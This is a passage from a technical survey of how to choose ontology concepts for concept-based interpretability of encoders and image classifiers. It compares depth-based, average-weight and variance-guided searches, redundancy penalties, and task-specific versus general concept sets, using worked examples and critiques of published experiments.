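One can choose concepts from an ontology without any search by taking every category at the same depth. Simhi and Markovitch call on this option when they want a general set. If $C^{*}$ is the whole ontology and $d(c)$ is the depth of concept $c$, the set for depth $i$ is

$$C^{i}=\{c\in C^{*} : d(c)=i\}$$

In Wikipedia's category graph, the first three fixed-depth sets contain 37, 706 and 3,467 concepts. Such sets are easy to reproduce because two teams that use the same release of the graph and the same cleaning rules get the same list, and neither has to choose a corpus.

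Selecting every concept down to a fixed depth allows very few set sizes. The set grows about 19-fold from depth 1 to depth 2 and about fivefold from depth 2 to depth 3, so a team that wants 100 concepts has to choose between 37 and 706. A fixed depth also gives every subject the same level of detail. To explain a model of restaurant reviews, one might want several kinds of food and only one concept for religion, but going one level deeper into food means going one level deeper into every other subject.

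A search can instead include concepts from different depths. It starts with broad concepts and expands some of them by adding their children to the set. The two algorithms below differ in how they choose the concept to expand and the children to add.

### Expanding the concept with the highest average

The algorithm of Simhi and Markovitch is called selective refinement. It uses a contextual corpus $T$ and repeats these steps until the set has the required size:

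1. For each concept in the current set, compute its average weight on the corpus:

$$w(c)=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}\mathrm{sim}\big(f(t),\hat{c}\big)$$

2. Pick the concept with the highest average.
3. Rank its children by the siblings score described earlier, and add the top $p$ per cent of them to the set.
4. If the setting removeP is on, remove the parent. It is off by default.

The reasoning is that a high average weight means the texts discuss a concept a lot, so finer distinctions within that concept are useful.

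There is a simpler way to see what step 2 does. If all the vectors have length 1, the similarity is a dot product, and the average can move inside it:

$$w(c)=\hat{c}\cdot\mu,\qquad \mu=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}f(t)$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of all the text vectors, so the algorithm expands the concept closest to it in direction. This works well when the corpus has one main subject. But if half the texts are football reports and half are election reports, the average lies between the two, and a vague concept that fits both a little may score higher than "football" or "elections".

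The share $p$ determines how many expansions it takes to fill the set. The 37 top categories have about 19 children each, so a search that started from them and kept every child would pass 100 concepts after four expansions, and those four choices would decide the whole list. Keeping only five children each time would allow 13 expansions, which could spread the detail over more subjects but would discard most of the children of every expanded concept.

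If the search adds "football" and "tennis" but discards "rowing", a text about rowing can still score high on the parent, "sport". This is a good reason to keep the parent. However, the parent takes up a place in the set, and its score will usually overlap with those of its children.

When the texts have class labels, Simhi and Markovitch add an entropy term to the choice of concept. Entropy measures how evenly something is spread over several classes. For shares $q_1,\dots,q_m$ that add up to 1, it is

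$$H=-\sum_{k=1}^{m}q_k\log_2 q_k$$

Entropy could help distinguish concepts that have the same average weight. In a corpus with equal numbers of sports and politics articles, suppose one concept has a weight of 0.4 on every article, and another has 0.7 on sports articles and 0.1 on politics articles. Both average 0.4. The first concept's total weight is split evenly between the two classes, which gives an entropy of 1 bit, while 7/8 of the second's is on sports articles, which gives about 0.54 bits.

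### Four news items

A small invented example shows the algorithm at work. The corpus has four news items about politics, two of which involve sport:

- Text 1: a football association elects a new president after a minister steps in.
- Text 2: parliament debates funding for the Olympic team.
- Text 3: the opposition wins a regional election.
- Text 4: parliament passes a tax bill.

The search starts with two concepts, "Sport" and "Politics". "Sport" has two children, "Football" and "Sports by year", and "Politics" has one, "Elections". The table gives the similarity of each text to each concept.

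| Concept | Text 1 | Text 2 | Text 3 | Text 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sport | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.350 |
| Football | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.300 |
| Sports by year | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.375 |
| Politics | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.475 |
| Elections | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.450 |

Suppose we want three concepts and keep all children. "Politics" has a higher average (0.475) than "Sport" (0.35), so selective refinement expands "Politics" and adds "Elections". The result is "Sport", "Politics" and "Elections".

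If we want four concepts, the search has to continue. "Politics" still has the highest average, so the program expands it again, but this only produces "Elections", which is already in the set. The set stays at three concepts, and the program repeats this step forever. The printed pseudocode doesn't prevent this, so a working program needs an extra rule, such as keeping a record of the concepts it has already expanded. It also needs to skip concepts without children, because "Elections" comes next at 0.45 and has none. With both rules, the search moves on to "Sport".

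Removing parents changes the outcome. After the first expansion, "Elections" replaces "Politics", so the set still has only two members. The search then expands "Sport" and replaces it with its two children. The final set is "Elections", "Football" and "Sports by year", none of which is a natural label for the tax bill.

### Expanding where the texts differ

All four texts score about the same on "Politics", so that score doesn't distinguish them. Bidusa and Markovitch therefore replaced the average with the variance, which measures how much the scores differ between texts. They list three aims for a concept set. It should capture the main ideas in the corpus, separate ideas that differ, and keep enough variance in the texts' scores together that they do not collapse into a small part of the concept space.

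The variance of the corpus with respect to a concept is

$$V_T(c)=\mathrm{Var}\big(\{\hat{c}\cdot g(t) : t\in T\}\big)$$

where $g$ is the part of the model before the Concept Layer, as in the previous section. Because $g(t)$ need not have length 1, part of this variance can come from differences in the length of the vectors, even between texts that point in the same direction.

For a concept $c$ and one of its children $s$, the variance gain is the difference between their variances:

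$$VG(c,s)=V_T(s)-V_T(c)$$

Bidusa and Markovitch modelled variance gain on information gain, which decision-tree algorithms use to choose the next question. Unlike information gain, variance gain needs only texts, not labelled examples.

The eligible successors of a concept are the children whose gain exceeds a threshold $thr$ and that are not yet in the set $C_f$:

$$ES(c,thr)=\{s\in Succ(c) : VG(c,s)>thr,\ s\notin C_f\}$$

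Here $Succ(c)$ stands for all the children of $c$. The average variance gain of a concept is the mean gain of its eligible successors:

$$AVG(c,thr)=\frac{1}{|ES(c,thr)|}\sum_{s\in ES(c,thr)}VG(c,s)$$

The search then runs as follows:

1. Start with an initial set, by default the root alone, and take the first threshold.
2. Put every concept in the set into a queue, ordered by average variance gain.
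3. Take the concept with the highest value out of the queue, add all its eligible successors to the set, and record the concept as expanded.
4. Put each of those successors into the queue with its own average variance gain, unless it is already there or the search has already expanded it.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the queue is empty. If the set is still too small, lower the threshold and return to step 2.
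6. If the set is too large, remove the concepts added last.

The record of expanded concepts prevents the endless loop in the previous example. The average is undefined for a concept with no eligible successors, because the formula divides zero by zero. The pseudocode still puts such concepts in the queue, so the program has to assign them some value.

Bidusa and Markovitch describe selection as stopping once the set reaches the target size, but their pseudocode continues until the queue is empty and then trims the set. Both versions keep the same concepts, because trimming removes the latest additions, though the pseudocode can take longer. With a low threshold, it could work through a large part of Wikipedia's nearly two million categories and then discard all but 100. The pseudocode also does not rank the children of a single concept, so if only some of the last group of children fit,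 which ones stay depends on the order in which the program stored them.

"Sport" has an average score of 0.35 on the four news items. The four scores differ from this average by 0.25, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.25, so the mean of the squared differences is 0.0425. The same calculation gives the variance gains for the other concepts.

| Parent | Child | Variance of parent | Variance of child | Variance gain |
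|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sport | Football | 0.0425 | 0.0850 | 0.0425 |
| Sport | Sports by year | 0.0425 | 0.0231 | −0.0194 |
| Politics | Elections | 0.0006 | 0.0025 | 0.0019 |

With a threshold of 0, "Football" is the only eligible successor of "Sport", and "Elections" is the only one of "Politics". The average gain is 0.0425 for "Sport" and about 0.0019 for "Politics", so the search expands "Sport" and adds "Football". A set of three therefore contains "Sport", "Politics" and "Football", whereas selective refinement chose "Elections" as the third concept. If we want four concepts, the search adds "Elections" next. It adds "Sports by year" only if we want five, and only once the threshold has dropped below −0.0194.

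"Football" is the more useful addition for telling these texts apart, because it scores 0.8 on the story about the football association and 0.2 on the one about the Olympic team, while "Sport" scores almost the same on both. "Elections" would be more useful to a reader who wants to know what the corpus is mostly about, since elections feature in two of the four stories and football in one.

The variance gain compares each child only with its own parent, so a child of a low-variance parent can be selected ahead of a child that separates the texts much better. In the example, "Sports by year" has about nine times the variance of "Elections", but only "Elections" passes the threshold, because its parent, "Politics", has very low variance.

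The averaging in $AVG$ has a similar effect. A concept with one eligible child at a gain of 0.05 ranks above a concept with ten eligible children at 0.04 each, although expanding the second would add a larger number of useful concepts. This matters most near the end of the search, when few places remain in the set.

A negative threshold lets the search add a child with less variance than its parent. Bidusa and Markovitch want this because a weak child may have strong grandchildren that the search would otherwise miss. But the algorithm removes concepts only in the final trimming, so the weak child stays in the set at least until then. If the search goes through two weak concepts to reach a strong one, all three take up places in the set.

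The same applies to the starting point. "Main topic classifications", the root of Wikipedia's category graph, appears in the published lists for Yelp and DBpedia, where it is uninformative. The list for AG News, a collection of news articles in four classes, leaves out the root but includes "World", "Sports", "Business", "Science" and "Technology". These are nearly the names of the classes, so the search probably started from them. If so, people chose those five concepts and the search added the rest.

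Both algorithms tend to miss rare subjects. Suppose that a share $q$ of the texts scores higher on a concept than the rest by an amount $\Delta$. The variance is then

$$V=q(1-q)\Delta^2$$

For a subject that comes up in half the texts, this is $0.25\,\Delta^2$. For one that comes up in 2 per cent of them, it is about $0.02\,\Delta^2$, or a thirteenth as much. The rarer subject also has little effect on the average, raising it by only $0.02\,\Delta$. A search guided by restaurant reviews could easily miss food poisoning, even if the model reacts strongly to every mention of it.

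### Near-duplicates in the published lists

The AG News list of Bidusa and Markovitch includes both "Sport by year" and "Sports by year", and both "Sport by decade" and "Sports by decade". The Yelp list has "Dance" and "Dances", "Theatre" and "Theatres", and "Language" and "Languages". Wikipedia's editors may well have intended a distinction in each case. But if the encoder receives only the names, which differ by one letter, it probably gives the two concepts very similar vectors.

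The variance score cannot detect this. We can write it as

$$V_T(c)=\hat{c}^{\top}\Sigma\,\hat{c}$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the text vectors, a table of how each pair of numbers in those vectors varies together. The only thing in this formula that depends on the concept is its own vector. Two concepts with nearly the same vector therefore get nearly the same variance, and if they also have the same parent, they get nearly the same gain. When one of them passes the threshold, the other usually does too. The condition $s\notin C_f$ excludes only a category that is itself in the set, not one that means the same.

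A concept that nearly duplicates its parent has a gain of about zero, so it misses the threshold at first but enters the set as soon as the threshold falls slightly below zero.

Principal component analysis, a standard way to summarise vectors with fewer numbers, starts from the same formula. It first finds the direction with the highest variance, then looks for each next direction only among those at right angles to the ones already found, so it never picks the same direction twice. The variance-guided search has no such rule. Bidusa and Markovitch's third aim is that the scores should not collapse into a small part of the space. This is a property of the whole set, but their algorithm scores one concept at a time.

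The AG News list suggests that this is also a practical problem. About 40 of its 100 concepts concern sport, including "sports venue architects", "sports venue managers" and "disasters in sports venues". Only about eight concern business, another of the four classes. Sports articles may differ in more ways than business articles do, and some of the imbalance may come from how Wikipedia's editors divide up sport. Still, a third concept about sports venues is unlikely to add more than a ninth about business would.

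Selective refinement also scores concepts one at a time, because the average weight depends on a single concept vector and the average text. Its choice of children may increase the overlap, because the siblings score is higher for children that the editors categorised similarly.

Besides taking up places on the list, near-duplicates make a Concept Layer's conversion from scores back to the model's vector very sensitive to edits, as the previous section showed. A person who wants to remove a subject's influence on the model also has to find every version of it on the list. For example, turning down "Sport by year" does little while "Sports by year" still carries the same information.

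### Subtracting the overlap

The standard remedy in statistics is to score each candidate by what it adds to the concepts already chosen. *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies one version of this to concept bottleneck models. The model has several output layers. One uses the first 8 concepts, the next uses the first 16, and so on up to the full list. A person with little time can then check and correct only the first few concepts. For this to work, the most useful concepts have to come first and should not repeat each other.

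Chen and colleagues build the order one concept at a time. If $S$ is the set of concepts chosen so far and $y$ is the answer the model has to predict, the next concept is the one with the highest value of

$$I(c_i;y)-\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{c_j\in S}I(c_i;c_j)$$

The symbol $I$ stands for mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity tells us about another:

$$I(X;Y)=\sum_{x,y}P(x,y)\,\log\frac{P(x,y)}{P(x)P(y)}$$

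Mutual information is zero when two variables are independent. The first term in the score, relevance, is high for a concept that tells us a lot about the answer. The second, redundancy, is high for a concept that we could largely predict from those already on the list. Statisticians call this method "minimum redundancy maximum relevance".

Chen and colleagues give the example of a robin. "Has red breast" and "has red chest" both help to identify the bird, but once the method has chosen "has red breast", "has red chest" adds almost no information. Its score drops, and the method picks something like the shape of the beak instead.

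They tested the order on the bird photographs and 112 attributes that Koh and colleagues used. With only eight attributes, their model reached an F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) of nearly 34 per cent, while a model with the attributes in random order reached about 3 per cent. With 16 attributes, the gap was nearly 40 points. The gap disappeared with all 112, because the order no longer matters.

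However, a random order ignores both relevance and redundancy, so this comparison does not show that subtracting the overlap helped. A fairer test would compare the full score with relevance alone. Chen and colleagues also tried ranking attributes by the size of their weights in an ordinary bottleneck model trained on all 112. This ranking has no explicit penalty for overlap, yet it closely matched their own (rank correlation 0.934), and correcting the attributes in that order raised accuracy almost as fast.

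The published ranking suggests why. The attributes' relevance ranges from about 0.16 to 0.69, but the redundancy penalty never exceeds 0.0703. The attribute with the largest penalty, black breast, would rank 13th on relevance alone and falls only to 18th, behind black underparts, black belly and black throat. The penalty moves black belly out of the top eight, but the same 19 attributes rank highest with or without it.

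The penalty is small because the formula averages over all the chosen concepts. If 50 concepts are already on the list and a candidate is an exact copy of one of them, the mutual information between the two copies is at most $\ln 2$, or about 0.693, for a yes-or-no attribute. Dividing by 50 means the match adds less than 0.014 to the penalty. A duplicate adds less to the penalty as the list grows, even though duplicates become more likely. Using the largest overlap with any chosen concept, instead of the average, would avoid this.

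The relevance term has a peculiarity on these data too. The top attribute has a relevance of 0.6931, which is $\ln 2$ to four decimal places. A yes-or-no attribute can reach that value only if the species determines it completely, which fits the labels of Koh and colleagues, who gave all birds of a species the same attributes. With such labels, knowing the species leaves no uncertainty about the attribute, and the relevance equals the attribute's entropy:

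$$I(c;y)=H(c)$$

The entropy and the variance are both highest when half the birds have the attribute. On this dataset, ranking by relevance should therefore give the same order as ranking by variance, which is Bidusa and Markovitch's criterion and uses no labels.

This also casts doubt on the names in the ranking. A relevance of 0.6930 for orange bills means that about half the birds in the photographs have orange bills, and 0.6764 for orange wings means that at least two-fifths have orange wings. That is implausible for a collection of mostly North American birds, so the names are probably attached to the wrong attributes. This mistake wouldn't change the order or the accuracy, which are calculated without the names, but it would badly mislead anyone trying to correct the model.

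The relevance term can also select the label that the model is supposed to predict. On CelebA, a dataset of face photographs, the task was to predict whether people had labelled a face as attractive. Chen and colleagues say that the remaining attributes served as concepts, but their ranking covers all 40 attributes and places "Attractive" among the highest. If the model they tested used that ranking, its nearly perfect accuracy after three corrections is unsurprising, because one of those corrections would have supplied the answer.

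### Combining the overlap with a search

Chen and colleagues' method starts from a fixed list, so it needs some changes before it can guide a search through an ontology. Comparing every pair of Wikipedia categories would take well over a trillion calculations, but a search that adds one concept at a time only has to compare the current candidates with the concepts already in the set, which takes little compute for 100 concepts. The scores are also continuous rather than yes-or-no labels, and a set for general use has no answer $y$ to measure relevance against.

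Variance can solve both problems. Instead of asking how much variance a candidate has, we can ask how much is left after predicting its scores as well as possible from the concepts already chosen. With one chosen concept $c$ and a linear prediction, the remaining variance of a candidate $s$ is

$$V_T(s\mid c)=V_T(s)-\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(c,s)^2}{V_T(c)}$$

where the covariance, $\mathrm{Cov}(c,s)$, measures how far the two scores rise and fall together. For the four news items, with "Sport" already in the set, this gives:

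| Candidate | Variance | Variance left after "Sport" |
|---|---|---|
| Football | 0.0850 | 0.0319 |
| Elections | 0.0025 | 0.0024 |
| Sports by year | 0.0231 | 0.0001 |

"Football" still ranks highest. "Sports by year" loses over 99 per cent of its variance because its scores rise and fall almost exactly with those of "Sport". "Elections" keeps nearly all of its small variance and now ranks above "Sports by year" because it adds information that "Sport" does not. In the original algorithm, it ranked higher only because its parent was so weak.

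AnyBottle, the method of Stammer and colleagues, applies a similar principle to the features of a sparse autoencoder. In an ontology, some overlapping concepts are redundant, such as "Sport by year" and "Sports by year", but others are worth keeping. "Football" has a correlation of 0.79 with "Sport", yet a reader who sees both scores can tell whether a text is about football in particular or sport in general.

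## Selecting for one task or for general use

The contextual corpus determines whether the two search algorithms return a task-specific or a task-agnostic concept set, and neither algorithm has a separate setting for this. For example, a search returns a task-specific set if the corpus consists of restaurant reviews, and a task-agnostic set if it is a broad sample of texts on many subjects. A fixed-depth set is also task-agnostic.

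Simhi and Markovitch explained the sentence "This is now a very contagious virus" with a task-specific concept set and with a general one. For the task-specific set, they used the first ten sentences of the news article containing that sentence as the corpus. The fourth and fifth concepts in the resulting explanation were "COVID-19 pandemic in Europe" and "COVID-19 pandemic in Asia", which lie five steps below the root. With the top-level categories as the general set, the first three concepts were "mass media", "people" and "health".

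The task-specific explanation is more informative, but the corpus also influences it. The sentence doesn't name a disease, and the search probably added the pandemic categories because the rest of the article was about COVID-19. The ranking can't show whether the encoder connects the sentence with COVID-19 in particular unless the list has equally detailed categories for influenza or Ebola.

Sometimes there is no suitable corpus. Simhi and Markovitch had no contextual text for one of their tests, so they used the fixed-depth set for depth three. The test used 1,000 triplets of sentences, each triplet from a single Wikipedia article, and the task was to decide which of two sentences was more similar to the third. The concept scores and the original vectors gave the same answer for 82 per cent of the triplets, compared with about 50 per cent expected from guessing.

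### Collecting the neighbours of class names

One can also build a task-specific set from the class names, without a corpus. In *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) look up each class in ConceptNet, a graph of everyday knowledge, and collect every concept linked to it by one of five relations: hasA (a cat has whiskers), isA (a dog is a canine), partOf (a bumper is part of a truck), HasProperty and MadeOf.

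Their image model, CLIP, has a text encoder and an image encoder that share one representation space. The text encoder turns a concept such as "whiskers" into a concept vector, and the method scores each image vector against it. A linear classifier then predicts the class from the scores, with a penalty that pushes most of its weights to zero. They call the bottleneck "post-hoc" because CLIP stays unchanged.

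This procedure follows each link for only one step, so cycles and long chains of topical links don't cause problems. But it gives no control over the size of the concept set. Using three photograph datasets, Yuksekgonul and colleagues obtained 206 concepts for the 10 classes of CIFAR-10 (about 21 per class), 527 for the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 (about 5 per class) and 822 for a task with 20 kinds of object from COCO-Stuff (about 41 per class).

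| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | COCO-Stuff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 88.8 | 70.1 | 77.0 |
| Bottleneck with 170 concepts from labelled pictures | 77.7 | 52.0 | 74.1 |
| Bottleneck with ConceptNet concepts | 83.3 | 60.0 | 75.5 |
| ConceptNet bottleneck plus a classifier on the original vector | 87.4 | 69.1 | 76.9 |

The CIFAR columns give accuracy and the COCO-Stuff column gives mean average precision, both in per cent. The ConceptNet sets did better than the 170 general visual concepts on all three tasks. But they were also larger, three times as large on CIFAR-100, and their vectors came from text instead of example pictures, so the comparison doesn't show that choosing concepts for the task caused the improvement. The model in the last row recovers most of the remaining loss, but only by using information that the concepts do not express.

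CLIP also limits where this method works. Yuksekgonul and colleagues found CLIP reliable for everyday concepts such as "thorns" but less so for specialised ones such as "blue whitish veils", a sign of skin cancer. A successor, *Concepts from Representations* (2026), extracts candidate concepts from the model's representations instead of starting from class names. It uses a multimodal language model to summarise and score the candidates, then selects some for the bottleneck.

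### The Concept Layers experiment

Bidusa and Markovitch compared the two kinds of set. They inserted one or two Concept Layers of 100 concepts each into the six-layer encoder described earlier. The three tasks were sorting AG News articles into four subjects, Yelp reviews into good and bad, and DBpedia descriptions into 14 classes such as plants, albums and companies.

They tested each altered encoder with a new classifier trained on its output and with the classifier trained on the original encoder. The second test shows whether the altered encoder can replace the original in a finished system. The scores below are weighted F1 out of 100, which is close to accuracy on these datasets because the classes are the same size.

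| Concept set | Concept Layers | Classifier | AG News | Yelp | DBpedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original encoder) | 0 | Original | 91.63 | 90.78 | 98.25 |
| Task-agnostic | 1 | New | 91.76 | 90.44 | 98.39 |
| Task-agnostic | 2 | New | 91.74 | 90.54 | 98.32 |
| Task-specific | 1 | New | 91.85 | 90.84 | 98.32 |
| Task-specific | 2 | New | 91.77 | 91.11 | 98.32 |
| Task-agnostic | 1 | Original | 90.91 | 87.66 | 98.05 |
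| Task-agnostic | 2 | Original | 90.77 | 87.69 | 97.86 |
| Task-specific | 1 | Original | 90.91 | 89.50 | 98.09 |
| Task-specific | 2 | Original | 90.96 | 89.77 | 97.94 |

With a new classifier, every version stayed within about a third of a point of the original encoder. With the original classifier, the choice of concept set made a clear difference only on Yelp, where the task-specific version with one layer scored 89.50 and the task-agnostic one scored 87.66. Adding a second Concept Layer made little difference.

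The results are similar for the loss, which also penalises a classifier for confidence in wrong answers. With one Concept Layer and the original classifier, the loss rose by 32 per cent on Yelp for the task-agnostic version and 15 per cent for the task-specific one. On AG News it rose by 11 to 12 per cent for both.

Only the task-specific version used Yelp's training texts as well as Wikipedia for welding. This extra training could explain the whole gap, so the result doesn't show that concepts chosen for Yelp preserve more of the information needed for that task.

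With a new classifier, the gap between the two versions shrinks from 1.84 points to 0.40, so the task-agnostic version had kept nearly all the information needed to tell good reviews from bad. The old classifier used this information less effectively, probably because the vectors had moved. This makes the explanation more plausible, since welding on Yelp texts should reduce that movement. To separate the two causes, one would have to weld the task-agnostic set on Yelp texts and the task-specific set on Wikipedia alone, and compare all four combinations.

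Similar scores also don't guarantee similar answers. Simhi and Markovitch point out that two classifiers with 80 per cent accuracy may agree on only 60 per cent of cases. If we treat the F1 scores on Yelp as accuracies, the original classifier made mistakes on 9.22 per cent of reviews with the original encoder and on 12.34 per cent with the task-agnostic version. The two sets of answers could agree on 78 to 97 per cent of the reviews, depending on how many of the mistakes overlap. For the task-specific version, the range is 80 to 99 per cent.

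Even without the difference in training, high accuracy would not show that the concepts were well chosen. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, found that post-hoc bottlenecks can reach competitive accuracy with random directions in place of concepts. They explain this with a simplified case in which a model's vectors have $d$ numbers but all lie in a subspace of $m$ dimensions. Scores on $m$ random directions are then enough to reconstruct the original vector, so a classifier can give the same answer as before, even though the scores are meaningless. If the vectors of Yelp reviews vary mainly in fewer than 100 directions, almost any 100 concepts might be enough for high accuracy.

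The published list for Yelp supports this suspicion. The task is to judge sentiment, but none of the 100 concepts describes praise or complaint, and eight are about dance, including "dance magazines" and "dance equipment". The model still scored 90.84 with a new classifier, so information about sentiment must have leaked through the scores of unrelated concepts.

### What a task-specific set can hide

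A task-specific set may just repeat the task's classes. Many of DBpedia's classes have a matching Wikipedia category, so a search guided by DBpedia texts could return "plants" and "albums". The explanation would be that the model classified a text as an album because it scored high on "albums", which doesn't explain how the model recognised an album.

The published DBpedia list mostly avoids restating the class labels, but only because it leaves out so many of the dataset's subjects. None of its 100 concepts is about plants, animals, athletes, albums, films or villages. The AG News list is a better example of restated labels, because five of its concepts nearly match the names of the four classes.

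ConceptNet's isA relation adds the broader categories of each class, so the selected concepts are likely to restate the class. In the COCO-Stuff model, the five concepts with the highest weights for "spoon" were "eating utensil", "utensil", "cutlery", "crockery" and "flatware". Photographs of spoons in this dataset often include a bowl. An analyst would want to know whether the model relies on the bowl, but can't learn that from five near-synonyms of "spoon".

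The problem is worse when the concept's text contains the class name. *Pretrained Vision-Language Models Learn Discoverable Visual Concepts* describes a bird photograph that CLIP matched with "California Gull, which is four-limbed". The bird's name produced the match, and the attribute after it could be nonsense. Removing class names from the concepts is a simple precaution, but it leaves synonyms.

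Task-specific sets can also omit the concepts that would reveal a shortcut, a feature that happens to accompany a class in the training data. The top concepts for "cup" in the COCO-Stuff model included "dining table", which often appears in the same pictures. Yuksekgonul and colleagues note that their analysis can reveal such a bias only if the concept is in the set.

They also tested whether people could repair a model by removing concepts. In each of nine five-class tasks, one class had a shortcut. For example, every training picture of a keyboard also showed a cat, but the test pictures of keyboards had no cats. Thirty volunteers saw the ten ConceptNet concepts with the highest weights for the affected class and removed those that seemed likely to mislead the model. They removed 3.65 concepts on average, which raised accuracy on the affected class from 62.0 to 71.9 per cent. Removing the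 same number at random lowered it to 60.4 per cent.

The results for individual tasks suggest that the content of the set matters. In the keyboard task, where the shortcut was a cat, accuracy rose from 52 to 79 per cent. One of the other classes was "bird", whose neighbours may have supplied animal concepts that also responded to the cat. When the shortcut was a fireplace beside a television, the other classes were "bus", "cat", "computer" and "snowboard", and accuracy rose only from 42 to 46 per cent. In all four tasks where the shortcut was a cat or a dog, another class was an animal, and the average gain was 14 points, compared with about 7 in the other five. However, removing concepts also helped a lot when the shortcut was snow around cars, although none of the classes in that task had an obvious connection with snow.

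### What a general set costs

A task-agnostic set is more likely to contain an unexpected concept, but many of its places go to concepts unrelated to the text, and these can appear in the explanation. For a sentence about the search for life on Mars, the depth-three set gave "extraterrestrial life", then "Mesozoic life" and "Paleozoic life". The set that Simhi and Markovitch built from the article gave "life in space", "hypothetical life forms" and "discoveries by astronomer".

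A general set also increases the risk that an ambiguous name will match the wrong concepts. *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) used the 20,000 most common English words as its concept set. Its model linked the class "drake", a kind of bird, to "Rihanna", "Robbie" and "lyric", because the text encoder associates the name more strongly with the musician Drake. A list of words about birds would have prevented this mistake.

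Schmalwasser and colleagues show that a concept vector learned from example pictures can also become unreliable when reused for a new task, because the concept can look different there even if its meaning stays the same. For example, a vector for "striped" learned from photographs of clothes might not fit stripes on insects. To check for this, they propose training a simple classifier to distinguish the concept pictures from the task's own pictures. If the classifier succeeds easily, the concept scores are more likely to be wrong on the new task.

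Choosing a task-specific corpus does not fully avoid irrelevant concepts either. The task-specific lists for Yelp and DBpedia share 23 of their 100 concepts, including "veto", "Germanic religion" and "ancient artists". Restaurant reviews and encyclopedia entries about plants have nothing obvious in common that would justify these three. The overlap probably comes more from the structure of Wikipedia's graph near the root than from either task.

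### Comparing encoders on a shared set

A general set can stay the same for several models, which is hard to do with a task-specific search. Both search algorithms use the model's vectors, so they can produce different lists for two models with the same corpus. If one explanation includes football and the other doesn't, the reader has to check whether "football" was on both lists, which isn't necessary with a fixed-depth set.

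Simhi and Markovitch used the depth-three set to compare three encoders on "FC Barcelona" and "Manhattan Project". To check the results without concepts, they also measured how similar each encoder's vector for each text was to its vectors for two other phrases. For "FC Barcelona", the phrases were "Miami Dolphins", an American football team, and "politics in Spain". For "Manhattan Project", they were "nuclear bomb" and "New York".

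| Text | Encoder | Top three concepts | Similarity to team or bomb | Similarity to place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FC Barcelona | SBERT | Government of Spain, Spanish people, Catalan culture | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| FC Barcelona | SRoBERTa | Teams, sport by city, saints | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| FC Barcelona | ST5 | Team sports, sports teams, people in sports by organization | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Manhattan Project | SBERT | City-states, New York City nightlife, theatre by city | 0.49 | 0.74 |
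| Manhattan Project | SRoBERTa | Military projects, New York City nightlife, space programs | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| Manhattan Project | ST5 | Nuclear technology, nuclear power, nuclear energy | 0.84 | 0.79 |

The similarities agree with the concepts in every row. SBERT places both texts closer to the location in their names, while ST5 places them closer to the club and the bomb. SRoBERTa's concepts for "Manhattan Project" are mixed, and its two similarities are almost equal.

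The numbers are comparable only within a row, because ST5 gives high similarities to everything in the table. Its differences of 0.04 and 0.05 are small, so the check supports the finding about SBERT much better than the one about ST5. The check also covers only two texts, with phrases that the researchers picked. Still, anyone choosing an encoder for a search engine would want to know that SBERT might associate a football club with Spanish politics, which an accuracy score would not reveal.

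The same set also lets researchers compare the layers of one model. For the text "Government", Simhi and Markovitch found that "transport", "medicine" and "corruption" ranked low in BERT's initial layer but were the top three in its final layer.

### Concept sets for generative models

The experiments so far concern encoders and image classifiers. Researchers working on models that write text have also had to choose between a fixed general list of concepts and a list for the case at hand, but they take the concepts from sources other than ontologies. *From Found to Designed* (2026) observes that research on concept-based training objectives, structured generation and models with built-in knowledge graphs has "evolved largely in isolation", which may be one reason ontology search has not been adopted for models that write text.

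Steerling-8B, a language model that Guide Labs released in February 2026, uses a general set. According to *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, the company divided documents into chunks, tagged each chunk with concepts and merged the tags into a single library. The model's internal state is the sum of contributions from these concepts, contributions from concepts that the model discovered in training, and a remainder. Users can strengthen or suppress a concept while the model writes. A Concept Layer discards whatever its 100 concepts cannot express, but Steerling-8B can keep such information in the discovered concepts or the remainder. An incomplete list therefore does less damage to the output, although it also makes the explanation incomplete.

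*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) describes Concept Lens, a method that proposes new candidate concepts for each query instead of using a fixed list, then ranks them against the model's internal state. Given an existing lens to start from, preparing Concept Lens for all 52 layers of Qwen3.6-27B took 0.1 hours on one graphics processor. A comparable method with a fixed bank of concepts needs 20 to 30 hours and $1,500 to $2,000 in fees for other models. However, Concept Lens does noticeably better when researchers add the right concept to the candidates, so missing concepts remain a major source of error even with a new list for each query.

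### Choosing a set for auditing, debugging or intervention

For an audit, a task-agnostic set is the better default. An auditor wants to find things nobody expected, and a set built from the task's texts or class names is likely to leave those out. The auditor should choose the set before looking at any results and keep it the same for every model in the comparison. The drawback is a longer list with many irrelevant scores.

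Debugging usually starts from known mistakes on one task, so a task-specific set is more useful, and the corpus should include the failed examples. The set should not contain the class names or their synonyms. The analyst should also add some concepts from outside the task, such as objects and backgrounds that often appear with each class, because the search is not designed to include them. If the model's behaviour still makes no sense, it is worth repeating the analysis with a general set before concluding that the model has no shortcut.

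Intervention needs a short, task-specific set that includes the concept to be changed and few near-duplicates of it. Before trusting the result, one should also check that intervening does not itself reduce accuracy. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) tested this on bottleneck models that classify pictures of robots. It "corrected" concepts to the values the model had already predicted, which left the concepts unchanged. With automatically generated concepts, accuracy still fell by about as much as when the researchers supplied the true values.

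## Selecting ontology classes for individual neurons

The searches described so far choose one list of concepts for a whole representation. Concept Induction, which Hitzler's group uses, instead looks for an ontology class for each neuron. A neuron is one of the numbers in a model's vector, and its activation is its value for a given input. A layer of 64 neurons can get up to 64 labels, which together make a concept set.

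### From activations to a class expression

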